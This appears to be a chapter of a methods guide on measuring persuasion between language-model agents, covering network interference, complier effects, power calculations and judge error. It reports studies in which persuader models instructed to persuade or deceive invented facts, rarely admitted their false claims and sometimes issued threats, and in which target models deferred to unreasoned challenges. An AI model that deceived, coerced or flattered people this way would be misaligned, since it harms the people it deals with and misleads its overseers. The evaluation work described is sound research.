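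Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use this approach to find which links in a team of models are worth keeping. They block the messages on one link, leave the agents, prompts and other links unchanged, and run the team again. To allow for random variation, they take five samples from the original network and five from the blocked one. They measure the team's task performance rather than the agents' beliefs, and they set an effect to zero if blocking the link improves the result. A persuasion study should keep the negative values, since a relay can make an argument less convincing.

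Three details need attention in a persuasion study.

If the simulator deletes a relay, the next item in the ranking takes its place in the feed, which may be another post by the persuader. Blocking relays would then increase direct exposure. Replacing each relay with neutral text of the same length avoids this.

The persuader also reads its feed and may argue differently when nobody reposts it. A rerun without relays can let the persuader adapt, which shows what would happen if a platform banned relays, or it can replay the persuader's original posts, which isolates the effect of the relays. *EDGE* (2026) uses a similar method to trace errors through agents' work. It repairs one step and reruns the steps after it, keeping the original results of all tool calls, so any later change must come from the repair.

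A filter can miss a neighbour who turns the persuader's argument into a new post. A stricter test records everything the neighbours write in a run without a persuader, then shows the target those messages alongside the persuader's real posts. This removes all of the persuader's influence on the neighbours, including any the filter would miss. However, recorded messages can't respond to the target, so the test also removes any influence that travels from the target to its neighbours and back.

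### When the order of blocking matters

Recorded messages make it possible to test each route alone. Suppose the target's shift, compared with a run without a persuader, is as follows:

| | Neighbours' messages from the run without a persuader | Neighbours' messages from the run with a persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader's own posts hidden | 0 | 0.10 |
| Persuader's own posts shown | 0.14 | 0.20 |

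Blocking relays in the full network reduces the shift from 0.20 to 0.14, so relays appear to contribute 0.06. Blocking the persuader's own posts instead reduces it from 0.20 to 0.10, and the remaining 0.10 comes from relays. Both calculations are correct, but their results differ because the routes overlap. A target that has already accepted an argument from the persuader shifts less when a neighbour repeats it.

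Routes can also reinforce each other. Suppose direct posts alone produced a shift of 0.08, relays alone 0.05, and the two together 0.20. Blocking relays would then remove 0.12 and blocking direct posts would remove 0.15, which add up to 0.27, more than the whole effect. One possible reason for such reinforcement is that a target needs to hear the argument from the persuader and then see that its neighbours agree.

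An experimenter who wants a single split can average the two orders. In the table, this gives 0.08 to relays and 0.12 to direct posts, for a total of 0.20. But averaging is a convention for dividing the overlap, so the experimenter should also report the four original numbers beside it.

Batra and colleagues split one model's message to another into its answer and its reasoning, and found both kinds of departure from simple addition. They measured how far each part moved the receiving model towards the sender's answer in logits, where adding 0.69 doubles the odds. On Qwen3.5-9B, the effects of the two parts added up to almost exactly the effect of the whole message. On Llama-3.1-8B, their sum fell 0.69 short of the whole, so the parts worked better together. On Gemma-4-E4B, their sum exceeded the whole by 0.43, so the parts overlapped. The effects of two routes through a network may not reliably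 add up either.

The same study shows that a block can remove too much or too little. The researchers stopped the reader's attention mechanism, the part of a model that draws on earlier text, from accessing the other models' messages. They compared the result with replacing those messages with neutral filler. The block removed 132% of the messages' effect on Llama and 117% on Gemma, so it must have done something besides remove the messages. On Qwen, it removed only 80%, because most of that model's layers carry information forward by a route the block can't reach. A relay filter can have either fault, so it is worth testing on a run without a persuader, where it should change nothing.

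### Interference between units

The usual analysis of a randomised trial assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which treatment other people receive. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, point out that this assumption fails for infectious diseases, where a vaccine can protect people who never receive it. Statisticians use the term "interference" for any effect of one unit's treatment on another's outcome. An experimenter studying a persuasion network wants to measure this interference.

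In two-stage randomisation, the experimenter first randomly assigns whole groups to different levels of treatment, such as treating none or half of their members, and then randomly chooses who is treated within each group. The design for couples in the previous section works this way with groups of two. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) describes the main comparison, which is between untreated members of treated groups and members of groups where nobody was treated. Since none of the people compared were treated, any difference must have come through other people.

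To apply this design to models, an experimenter could run 60 copies of a network, 30 with a persuader and 30 without. In the networks with a persuader, the simulator would show the persuader's own posts only to a random half of the targets. Suppose the final averages are 0.50 in the networks without a persuader, 0.60 among the targets that couldn't see its posts and 0.70 among those that could. The indirect effect is 0.10, the direct effect is also 0.10 and the total is 0.20.

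These numbers match the example in which direct posts were blocked first. The two methods can give different results even when both are done well, because two-stage randomisation measures the effect of relays on targets that haven't heard from the persuader directly, while blocking relays measures how much they add when targets have also heard from it directly. There may also be fewer relays when the persuader can address only half of the network, so trying several proportions is worthwhile.

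The design depends on influence staying within each group. In a health trial in Honduras, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, researchers randomly assigned each village a proportion of households to treat, then chose those households at random. They had to assume that villages didn't influence one another. Separate simulated networks share no messages, so the assumption holds for them. The assumption fails within one connected network, because a target can be the neighbour of several others. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* warns that two-stage designs may not be feasible when neighbourhoods overlap.

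For a single connected network, the experimenter can use an exposure mapping, a rule that reduces the full list of who was treated to the part that matters for each target. *Causal inference in network experiments* (2023) gives a simple example that sorts people into four categories by whether they were treated and whether at least one of their friends was. Comparing people who have the same treatment status but differ in whether they have a treated friend estimates the effect of having one.

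Randomly choosing who is treated doesn't make these categories comparable, because well-connected people are more likely to have a treated neighbour. If each target has a 20% chance of seeing the persuader's posts, a target with one neighbour has a 20% chance of having a neighbour who sees them, while a target with five has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of having at least one. Well-connected targets would therefore be overrepresented in the exposed category, and they may respond differently for reasons unrelated to exposure.

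*Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) corrects for this with weights. The experimenter designed the random assignment, so they can calculate the probability of each exposure or estimate it by simulating the assignment many times. Each target's result is then weighted by one divided by the probability of the exposure that target received. An exposed target with one neighbour would have a weight of 5, and one with five neighbours a weight of about 1.5. A target with no neighbours has no chance of being exposed through a neighbour, so the comparison has to leave it out.

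The mapping is also correct only if any two assignments that put a target in the same category would produce the same outcome for that target. The category "at least one treated friend" groups targets with one treated friend together with targets who have ten. That would have been a poor assumption for Baumann and Starnini's agents, whose responses depended on how many contacts had shared a post. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) develops ways to check a proposed mapping against the data.

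Even a correct mapping doesn't show how the influence travelled. Aronow and Samii note that it doesn't distinguish a direct effect of a neighbour's treatment from one that works by changing the neighbour's own outcome. A neighbour might repost the persuader's argument without changing its own view, or be persuaded by it and spend the next six rounds defending the charge. The mapping counts both cases as having a treated neighbour. Researchers need both the exposure log and the neighbour's own probe scores to tell them apart. To show that the neighbour's change of mind mattered, they also need another rerun in which the neighbour still reposts the argument but writes everything else as it did in the run without a persuader.

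## Finding out what caused the measured shift

A randomised trial can show that a persuader made a difference without showing how. Suppose 34% of targets accept the road charge when a model is instructed to argue for it, and 22% accept it when the model is not. The 12-point difference may come from good arguments, invented facts, or longer conversations that gave targets more chances to say yes. If the targets are models, they may have agreed only because they were asked to. If another persuader achieves only 6 points, it may argue just as well but refuse half the time.

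The remedy depends on what caused the shift. Checking facts helps if invented facts changed the targets' minds, but not if the targets say yes to any request. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) raises a similar problem with treating a persuasion score as evidence that a model understands its audience. A persuader can succeed with memorised arguments, standard rhetorical techniques or facts the target hadn't heard, without working out what the target believes.

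### Being told to persuade, and trying to

An experimenter controls the instruction but not what the persuader does with it. The persuader may refuse, or present both sides and leave it there. This leads to three different quantities:

- The effect of the instruction is the difference in outcome between all runs with the instruction and all runs without it, whatever the persuader did.
- The effect among runs that tried compares only the runs in which the persuader followed the instruction with the baseline runs.
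- The effect on runs that try only when told is the difference persuasion makes in runs where the persuader would try if instructed but not otherwise. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect.

In this made-up example, the persuader refuses to argue about the most divisive topics, on which targets are also hardest to move:

| Topics | Share of runs | Targets that agree, no instruction | Targets that agree, with instruction |
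|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader willing to argue | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Persuader refuses | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 22% | 34% |

The effect of the instruction is 12 points. Comparing the runs in which the persuader tried (50%) with all the baseline runs (22%) gives 28 points, which is too high because the persuader tried only on the easier topics, where more targets would have agreed anyway. Randomisation doesn't prevent this selection bias, because the persuader tries or refuses after the experimenter has assigned the arms. If the persuader had refused on the easier topics instead, the comparison would have understated the effect of its attempts.

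The fair comparison is between 50% and 30%. Here the experimenter could make it topic by topic, but real persuaders often refuse in one run and comply in another on the same topic, so nobody can tell which baseline runs would have had a willing persuader. The answer can still be calculated. Runs in which the persuader refuses have the same outcome with or without the instruction, so the whole 12 points must come from the other 60%:

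effect on runs that try only when told = effect of the instruction / rise in the share of runs that try = 12 / 0.6 = 20 points

If the persuader also tried in 5% of baseline runs, the rise would be 55 percentage points and the result would be 21.8.

The calculation is valid only if the instruction affects the result solely by making the persuader try. Suppose runs with the instruction also lasted longer, and the extra turns added 3 points whether or not the persuader tried. Only the remaining 9 points would come from trying, and the true effect would be 9 / 0.6 = 15. The calculation also assumes that the instruction never stops a persuader from trying when it would have tried without the instruction.

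A company deciding whether to deploy a model with such an instruction needs the 12-point figure, because refusals are part of how the model behaves. The 20-point figure is more useful to someone worried about users who can get around the refusals.

### A negotiation over a meeting

Smith and colleagues estimate all three effects. In their scheduling task, two models assist two team leaders who need to meet for an hour. Each assistant sees only its own leader's calendar, which has eight slots. Each leader's preferred slot always clashes with something in the other leader's calendar, and exactly one slot is acceptable to both. The assistants exchange up to 12 messages, and the meeting goes ahead once both put a hold on the same slot.

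| Outcome | Score for the persuader | Baseline | Told to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its preferred slot | 1 | 2.7% | 36.3% |
| Another acceptable slot | 0.5 | 96.8% | 28.7% |
| A slot that clashes | 0 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| No meeting | 0 | 0% | 34.9% |
| Average score | | 0.511 | 0.506 |

Persuaders got their preferred slot far more often, but their average score hardly changed because about a third of the negotiations ended without a meeting. Scores also differed widely between targets. GPT-5.4-mini gave up the preferred slot in 62% of runs, and persuaders facing it scored about 0.71 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it up in only 1% of runs and offered a compromise in 94%. The persuader usually refused to compromise, 62% of the runs ended without a meeting, and the average score was about 0.19.

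It isn't clear that persuasion caused either the wins or the breakdowns. The instruction to persuade, unlike the baseline instruction, also told the assistant to hold its preferred slot unless the situation materially changed. In every run that ended without a meeting, the assistant held that slot to the end. Some targets may have given in because the assistant wouldn't move, rather than because its arguments convinced them. An extra arm in which the assistant holds its slot but gives no reasons would separate the effect of holding firm from the effect of arguing.

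The instruction changed the average score by −0.007. It also raised the share of runs with an attempt by 67.5 percentage points, so the effect on runs that try only when told was −0.007 / 0.675, or −0.010. The effect among runs that tried was +0.021. None of these effects differs reliably from zero, but including only the runs that tried changed the sign.

Another arm shows how the formula can fail. The persuader had the same goal and the same instruction to hold its slot, but was also told that it need not limit itself to the truth. This instruction raised the average score by 0.282 and the share of runs with a false claim by 60.1 percentage points, so the formula gives an effect of 0.470. Added to a baseline of about 0.51, that would mean that persuaders who lied only when given this instruction got their preferred slot nearly every time. Yet runs with a false claim scored only 0.26 above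 the baseline on average. Runs without one did at least as well, so the instruction must also have raised scores in some way other than through lying, and holding the slot is a likely explanation. Smith and colleagues don't treat the 0.470 as an effect of deception.

### False claims, unequal turns and refusals

In three further tasks, one model reviewed another's flawed proposal. Instructions to persuade, deceive or coerce all raised approval on average, and instructions to deceive raised it most. The tasks also revealed several measurement problems that could affect any persuasion study.

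The instruction to persuade forbade making things up, but 57% of the runs that received it contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs. The effect of that instruction therefore can't be attributed to honest persuasion alone. Asking the persuader whether it lied misses most of the runs with a false claim, because it admitted to a falsehood in only about a third of them. In the arm that allowed lying, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged its false claims in 18% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 100%, so an analysis that counts only admitted lies will overrepresent the models that admit lying more often.

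Dropping the runs with false claims brings back selection bias. A persuader may start inventing facts only after the target has rejected its honest case. Excluding those runs would then remove the most stubborn targets and make honest persuasion look more effective than it is. Smith and colleagues excluded runs with no attempt or a broken rule, which left 37% of the persuading runs and 91% of the baseline runs, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

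In the reviewing tasks, the target also had more chances to approve in persuading runs than in baseline runs. These extra turns violate the formula's condition because every run with the instruction includes them, whether or not the persuader tries to persuade.

Too few turns can hide an effect. In the scheduling task, a configuration error limited the arm that used threats to 8 messages instead of 12. About half of its runs reached that limit, including every run that ended without a meeting. Some of these might have ended in agreement with four more messages, so the researchers treat the measured effect as a minimum. In a pilot for another task, where one model tries to change the direction of another's research, the persuader succeeded in 20% of runs limited to 8 turns and 64% of runs limited to 16. The first figure comes from only 15 runs, but the gap is large. Extra turns may matter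 less after the first exchange, as they did for the nine models in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025).

Refusals can make a capable persuader look weak. In Smith and colleagues' study, a language model grader recorded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the reviewing runs that told it to coerce. A small effect of that instruction shows that the model is unwilling, but not how well its threats would work. The formula can't estimate how well threats work when the model makes too few of them. In each pairing with a Claude model as persuader, a threat appeared in at most 2 of 600 runs, so the researchers could not calculate the effect of threats.

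The refusal counts are uncertain because human annotators confirmed only 43% of the refusals that the grader flagged. In some flagged runs, the persuader had declined the target's request to revise the proposal, but had not refused its own instruction. Smith and colleagues therefore treat their refusal rates as upper limits.

### Agreement because someone asked

Models learn to be helpful, so a model target may change its answer simply because the other party wants it to. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested this by varying how much reasoning a challenge contained. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with another model's answer. Some challenges included the other model's full reasoning, some included only half of its sentences, and some gave only its answer. Others were casual, such as "Are you sure? I think the answer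 is C."

The targets were more likely to accept a challenge that included reasoning, even when the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion. But casual challenges swayed them more readily than formal critiques did, even when the casual challenges gave little or no justification. The targets were also more likely to accept an opposing answer when a user raised it as a follow-up than when they judged it side by side with their own. Part of what looks like persuasion in a conversation between models may therefore be deference to the user.

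A control condition can hold almost everything else constant and still not show which part of a message caused the shift. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes two versions of a conversation with the same question, answer choices and final instruction. In one, the user says "I don't have a preferred answer here." In the other, the user argues for an answer and adds that the model will surely agree. Any difference in the model's answers can't come from extra turns or a differently worded question, but it combines the effect of stating a preference with the effect of giving reasons. A third version that states the preference without reasons would show how much each contributes.

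The causes of a shift may also differ between human and model targets. In the Reddit study *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models and human readers disagreed about which replies were persuasive, mainly because of how the arguments were constructed, regardless of the type of claim. Testing models on different topics is therefore unlikely to make them a better substitute for people.

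### Whether the shift was good for the target

Even when the cause of a shift is known, the shift can be good or bad for the person who changed their mind. In the scheduling task, the harm is easy to identify because one leader's preferred slot always makes the other give up an hour that was already booked. Shifts on questions with right answers are also fairly simple to judge. Kim and Khashabi chose cases in which the target's first answer was wrong about half the time, and they calculated acceptance rates separately for right and wrong first answers. A target that accepts 70% of challenges whether its first answer was right or wrong is merely compliant, while one that accepts 20% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong is learning from the challenges.

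Political opinions can't be scored against a set of correct answers. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a model's influence on them by comparison with deliberative polls, a process that people may accept as fair even when they disagree about the result. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and then state their views again. If conversations with a model shift opinions in similar directions to those in the poll, the paper takes this as initial evidence that the model's influence is legitimate.

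The comparison covers 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the one in *DeliberationBench* to give every adult $1,000 a month. In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss a topic from the polls and the rest to talk about travel. The models were instructed to act as discussion partners, not to persuade.

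For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after talking with a model to the average change in the original poll. The two changes were positively related for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). These small p-values show that the match is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how close it is. The travel group showed no such relationship, so discussing the topic, rather than using a chatbot, probably caused the relationship in the other groups.

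The deliberative polls and the conversations with models differed, however, in their effects on polarisation. On a 0 to 10 scale, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not detectably change after the conversations. The spread of individual opinions also fell in the polls and rose after the conversations, although the rise wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than fellow citizens with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

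The researchers raise several objections to their own standard. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing material, so the polls can't be free of bias. The idea that citizens should settle questions this way comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data is American. The polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration. And a model might sometimes improve on a poll by supplying a fact the participants never heard, which the benchmark would count as a fault.

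A more serious weakness is that the benchmark compares shifts in opinion, although its appeal comes from how people reached their opinions. A model that invented statistics could push opinions in the same direction as a careful discussion. A model could also match the pattern across proposals while moving people much further than the polls did. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar shifts don't imply similar mechanisms, and advise against using the benchmark as a training target. The benchmark is better suited to finding cases that need investigation, especially where a model moves people away from a poll's result and the model's developer stands to gain.

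### Checks an evaluator can add

Every arm should have the same number of turns, and a rejection should end a run either in every arm or in none. The baseline persuader can fill its turns by answering the target's questions without taking a side. If the runs are already finished, the evaluator can compare the target's first decision in each arm. This gives every target one chance to agree, but it measures only the effect of the opening message.

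A truthfulness screen works best before the target reads a message. If a message contains a false claim, the screen returns it to the persuader to rewrite. The evaluator can then keep every run and avoid the selection bias that comes from discarding runs afterwards. The screen also needs checking. Smith and colleagues audited 104 transcripts and found that 23% of their grader's false-claim flags were wrong. Screens can also miss claims that nobody can verify, and true statements that mislead by leaving something out.

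An attempt log records whether the persuader argued, refused or gave up in each run, including baseline runs. Whoever fills it in should not know which arm a run belongs to. Errors in the log affect the formula's result. If the log misses a fifth of the attempts in the earlier example, the recorded share falls from 60% to 48%, and dividing the instruction's 12-point effect by that share gives 25 points instead of 20. Human judgement alone may not be enough to identify attempts, since pairs of Smith and colleagues' annotators agreed only 58% of the time on whether a persuader had attempted persuasion.

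The last check is an arm in which the persuader asks for agreement without giving any reasons. The evaluator can match its length to the full argument with the padding test described earlier. Combined with a truthfulness screen, it divides the shift into parts, as in this invented example where all four arms have equal turns:

| What the persuader may send | Targets that agree |
|---|---|
| Neutral information | 10% |
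| A bare request to support the charge | 22% |
| Arguments that pass the truthfulness screen | 34% |
| Any arguments | 40% |

Asking accounts for 12 of the 30 points, and giving reasons that pass the screen accounts for another 12. Removing the screen adds the remaining 6. An evaluator who had run only the conditions in the top and bottom rows would have credited all 30 points to the persuader's arguments.

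## How many runs are needed, and what to report

In the invented example above, removing the truthfulness screen raised agreement from 34% to 40%. With 100 runs in each arm, the 95% interval for that 6-point rise extends from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 19, so the experimenter couldn't say whether unscreened arguments were more, less or equally persuasive. More runs would narrow the interval, but they reduce only some kinds of noise.

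### Where the noise comes from

| Source | How it shows itself | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of text | The same prompts give a different outcome on a second run | More runs |
| Topic | Rates differ between topics by more than repeat runs on one topic do | More topics |
| Prompt wording | Rates change when someone paraphrases an instruction or a probe | Several wordings of each prompt |
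| Pairing of persuader and target | A persuader does well against one target and badly against another | More pairs, each with its own baseline |
| Judge error | The judge model and human readers label the same transcript differently | Human labels for a random sample from every arm |
| Model version | Repeating old runs months later gives different rates | Fixed versions, with all arms run in the same period |

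Models' default answers can differ greatly between topics. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, they averaged about 2 on a seven-point scale for statements about cultural norms and about 6 for statements about social values. The targets' final stances varied much more with these defaults than with the graph.

Baselines also depend on which models are paired. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, when nobody pressed Gemma 4 31B to approve, it approved 9% of the flawed proposals from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using the first baseline for both pairs would overstate Gemini's persuasive effect by almost 10 percentage points.

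Smith and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 in four of their tasks and Opus 4.7 in the fifth, because each was the current release when they ran the task. Any difference in Opus's results between the fifth task and the others could therefore come from the task or the model. The same problem can arise within one task. If an experimenter finishes the direct arm before starting the relayed one, and the provider updates the model in between, any effect of the update will look like an effect of the intermediary. Alternating between the arms prevents this, and repeating some of the earliest runs at the end shows whether the model changed.

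Most studies use one version of each prompt, so the effect of wording is easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues found that meaningless filler made messages more persuasive. They also varied the length limit in the persuader's prompt, and higher limits usually raised the persuasion rate, though not at every step. Suppose equally reasonable wordings give persuasion rates with a standard deviation of 6 points. A study that uses one wording for all 1,600 runs has a sampling error of 1.25 points, but its rate is typically about 6 points from the average over all wordings. Using eight wordings with 200 runs each would reduce the total error to about 2.5 points.

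### Runs per arm

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for 80% power is

runs per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. When both rates are near 50%, the formula simplifies to about 3.92 divided by the squared difference:

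| Difference to detect | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs.

For people's ratings on a scale, the number of people needed per arm is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d², where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the difference to detect. If σ is 25, detecting a 2-point difference between two persuaders takes about 2,450 people per arm. Adjusting for each person's first rating multiplies this number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between first and final ratings. If r is 0.8, about 880 people per arm are enough.

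A small study is also likely to exaggerate any effect it finds. Suppose the true effect is 5 points and each arm has 100 runs. An observed difference would have to be about 14 points or more to be statistically significant, and the study would get one that large about one time in nine. Any significant effect in the right direction would therefore be at least nearly three times the true effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating software agents, cites evidence of the same exaggeration in language benchmarks.

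Smith and colleagues calculated that, for a single combination of persuader, target and task, 80% power required an effect of about 13 points on a task with three scenarios (300 runs per arm) and about 25 points on a task with one scenario (100 runs per arm). The 25 points are close to the 20 in the table only because two differences nearly cancel out. First, their simulations assumed a baseline approval rate of about 5%, where outcomes vary less than they do near 50%, and this alone would let 100 runs detect about 12 points. Second, they set a much stricter threshold because they planned 216 tests, which raises the figure to about 22 points by the formula. Their simulations, which also let scenarios and model pairs vary, gave 24 to 25.

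Smith and colleagues planned for 40 runs per arm in each scenario when they kept only runs in which the persuader tried and broke no rules. With that many runs, a task with one scenario would have had less than 80% power to detect any effect smaller than 40 points.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* has 4,400 runs, but only two per configuration, started from different random seeds. Two runs provide almost no information about how much one configuration's results vary. With only two results, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 instead of 1.96, so the interval for the configuration's average extends about nine standard deviations in each direction. Researchers can still get a good estimate of the typical variation between runs by pooling the differences within the 2,200 pairs. The paper describes its percentages as descriptive and avoids drawing conclusions from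 small differences, which is sensible given this design.

### Why the retained share needs more data

An indirect comparison combines three uncertain rates. In the earlier example, these were 54% for the direct attempt (D), 34% through the intermediary (I) and 8% without a persuader (B), so the retained share (R) was (I − B) / (D − B) = 0.26 / 0.46, or 0.565.

Each rate p has a sampling variance V of p(1 − p)/n. With 100 runs per arm, the variances are 0.002484 for D, 0.002244 for I and 0.000736 for B. The standard error of the retained share is approximately

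√[V_I + R² × V_D + (1 − R)² × V_B] / (D − B)

= √[0.002244 + 0.000794 + 0.000139] / 0.46 ≈ 0.1225

The 95% interval is 0.565 ± 0.240, or about 0.33 to 0.81, so the data are consistent with the intermediary losing anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds of the persuader's effect. Because R is a ratio, the interval should be slightly lopsided, and a more exact calculation (Fieller's method) gives 0.34 to 0.83.

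A margin of 0.10 takes about 580 runs per arm, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 2,300. The relayed arm contributes 71% of the variance in this example and the baseline only 4%, so dividing the runs unequally helps. Splitting the same 300 runs into 163 relayed, 97 direct and 40 baseline would reduce the margin from 0.24 to 0.21.

A weak persuader makes the problem much worse, because the direct effect is the denominator of the share. If 18% of targets switch directly, 14% switch through the intermediary and 8% switch without a persuader, the share is 0.60. With 100 runs per arm, its interval runs from −0.24 to 1.44, so the intermediary could have reversed, blocked or strengthened the effect. The experimenter should then report the two effects in percentage points and leave out the share.

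### Runs that share a topic

The calculations so far treat every run as independent, but runs on the same topic tend to turn out alike, as rounds of conversation with the same person do. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, and its cost with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per topic. With 20 runs per topic and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. A thousand runs on 50 topics are then equivalent to 1,000 / 2.9, or about 345, independent runs. Five runs on each of 200 topics would be equivalent to about 714. With only 50 topics, no number of runs would be equivalent to more than 500 independent ones.

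Clustering would also widen the interval for the retained share. If the 100 runs in each arm were 20 runs on each of five topics, with the same correlation and different topics in each arm, the interval would go from 0.33–0.81 to about 0.16–0.97.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how misleading the usual interval can be. It tested school mathematics, not persuasion, but the design is similar because many problems were variants of the same template. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates raised the standard deviation of a model's score from 2.65 to 9.24 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed almost as narrow, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was 0.74, while for coding tasks from the same software project it was typically only about 0.04. An experimenter therefore has to estimate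 the correlation from a pilot.

Using the same topics in every arm recovers some of the lost precision by removing differences between easy and hard topics from the comparison. The remaining noise comes from variation in the effect across topics, so the design effect should use the correlation due to that variation.

Suppose an experimenter tests the same 100 topics once in each arm, and the direct message succeeds on 54 and the relayed one on 34. If 30 topics succeed in both arms, 24 succeed only directly and 4 only through the intermediary. The difference is 20 points, with a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 6.9 if each arm had used a separate set of topics. Pairing the topics therefore improves precision almost as much as doubling the number of runs. The corresponding test for paired yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's, which uses only the 28 topics where the arms disagree.

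A clustered bootstrap accounts both for runs that share a topic and for the retained share being a ratio. The experimenter randomly draws as many topics as the original study had, allowing repeats, then recalculates the retained share using all runs from every arm for each topic drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) resamples whole test items for the same reason.

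The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few topics. In Qiu's tests, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. With one project they never contained it, because there was nothing to resample. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, calculated with a correlation from pilot data, raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

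Larger experiments can still have few clusters. Smith and colleagues could detect average effects of about 2 points across their three reviewing tasks, but the 21,600 runs behind that figure cover only six scenarios. The result is precise for those scenarios but much less certain for new ones. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* has up to 410 probe changes in a single run, from 41 targets over ten rounds. Its basic regression treats these changes as independent. The versions with more controls allow for correlation within a run, but not between runs that share a statement or a graph.

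### Many comparisons

If 216 tests each have a 5% risk of a false alarm and there are no real effects, about 11 will look significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so Smith and colleagues required p-values below 0.05 / 216, or 0.00023, when planning their study. Detecting the same effect with 80% power at this threshold takes about 2.6 times as many runs as at 0.05.

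Other corrections cost less. Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60:

- Bonferroni compares each with 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, so only the first passes.
- Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first two pass, and the overall risk of any false alarm is still at most 5%.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 and accepts everything up to the last one that passes. Here that is the first three. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results, which is a weaker guarantee.

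Nine arms allow 36 pairwise comparisons, but an experimenter rarely needs them all. Choosing three or four before the first run, such as direct against relay and relay against paraphrase, keeps the correction for multiple comparisons small. The report can include any others as exploratory.

### Checking the judge model

It is best to use an outcome that needs no judge where possible. Smith and colleagues counted approvals in their reviewing tasks directly from the decisions the target submitted, so judge errors could affect the figures for attempts, refusals and false claims but not the approval rates.

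When a judge model labels who was persuaded, its errors usually shrink the measured effects. Suppose it labels 90% of persuaded targets and 10% of unpersuaded ones as persuaded. True rates of 54%, 34% and 8% then appear as 53.2%, 37.2% and 16.4%. The direct effect falls from 46 to 36.8 points and the indirect effect from 26 to 20.8. The retained share is still 0.565, because both effects shrink by the same factor.

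The retained share is reliable only if the judge is equally accurate in every arm. Targets that read a balanced retelling may write more polite, noncommittal replies, which the judge may mistake for agreement. If the judge wrongly labels 20% of unpersuaded targets as persuaded in the relayed arm but 10% elsewhere, the measured relayed rate is 43.8% and the measured retained share rises to 0.74. Experimenters therefore need human labels from each arm, made without knowing which arm a reply came from, as with the attempt log.

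Those labels can also correct the result. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 relayed runs and finds 37.2% persuaded. The judge and human readers both label another 200 runs, chosen at random. The judge finds 74 persuaded targets and the readers find 68, so the judge overcounts by 3 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 34.2%.

The 3-point correction has its own standard error of 2.2 points, because the judge and the readers disagreed on 20 of the 200 runs. The judge's rate has a standard error of 1.5 points. Combining them (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives 2.7, so the margin is 5.3 points. Ignoring judge error would have given a margin of 3.0, and using only the 200 human labels would have given 6.6. Correcting a judge's rate with human labels in this way is called prediction-powered inference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which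 covers small evaluations, cites work on planning how much data the method needs.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Smith and colleagues had 247 people check 300 transcripts. On yes-or-no questions about what the persuader did, they agreed with the judge 75% of the time (kappa 0.45). Two people reading the same transcript agreed with each other only 68% of the time (kappa 0.27). When they agreed, their answer matched the judge's in 84% of cases. The low agreement between people suggests that some questions were unclear, and a correction based on one person's labels would have carried that confusion into the result.

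Removing known kinds of error by rule may still leave many errors in the data. The audit found that 23% of the judge's false-claim flags were wrong. Smith and colleagues then removed five common kinds of mistake from the whole dataset, which eliminated 5,843 of 91,114 findings, or about 6%. If the audited transcripts were typical, most of the wrong flags remained.

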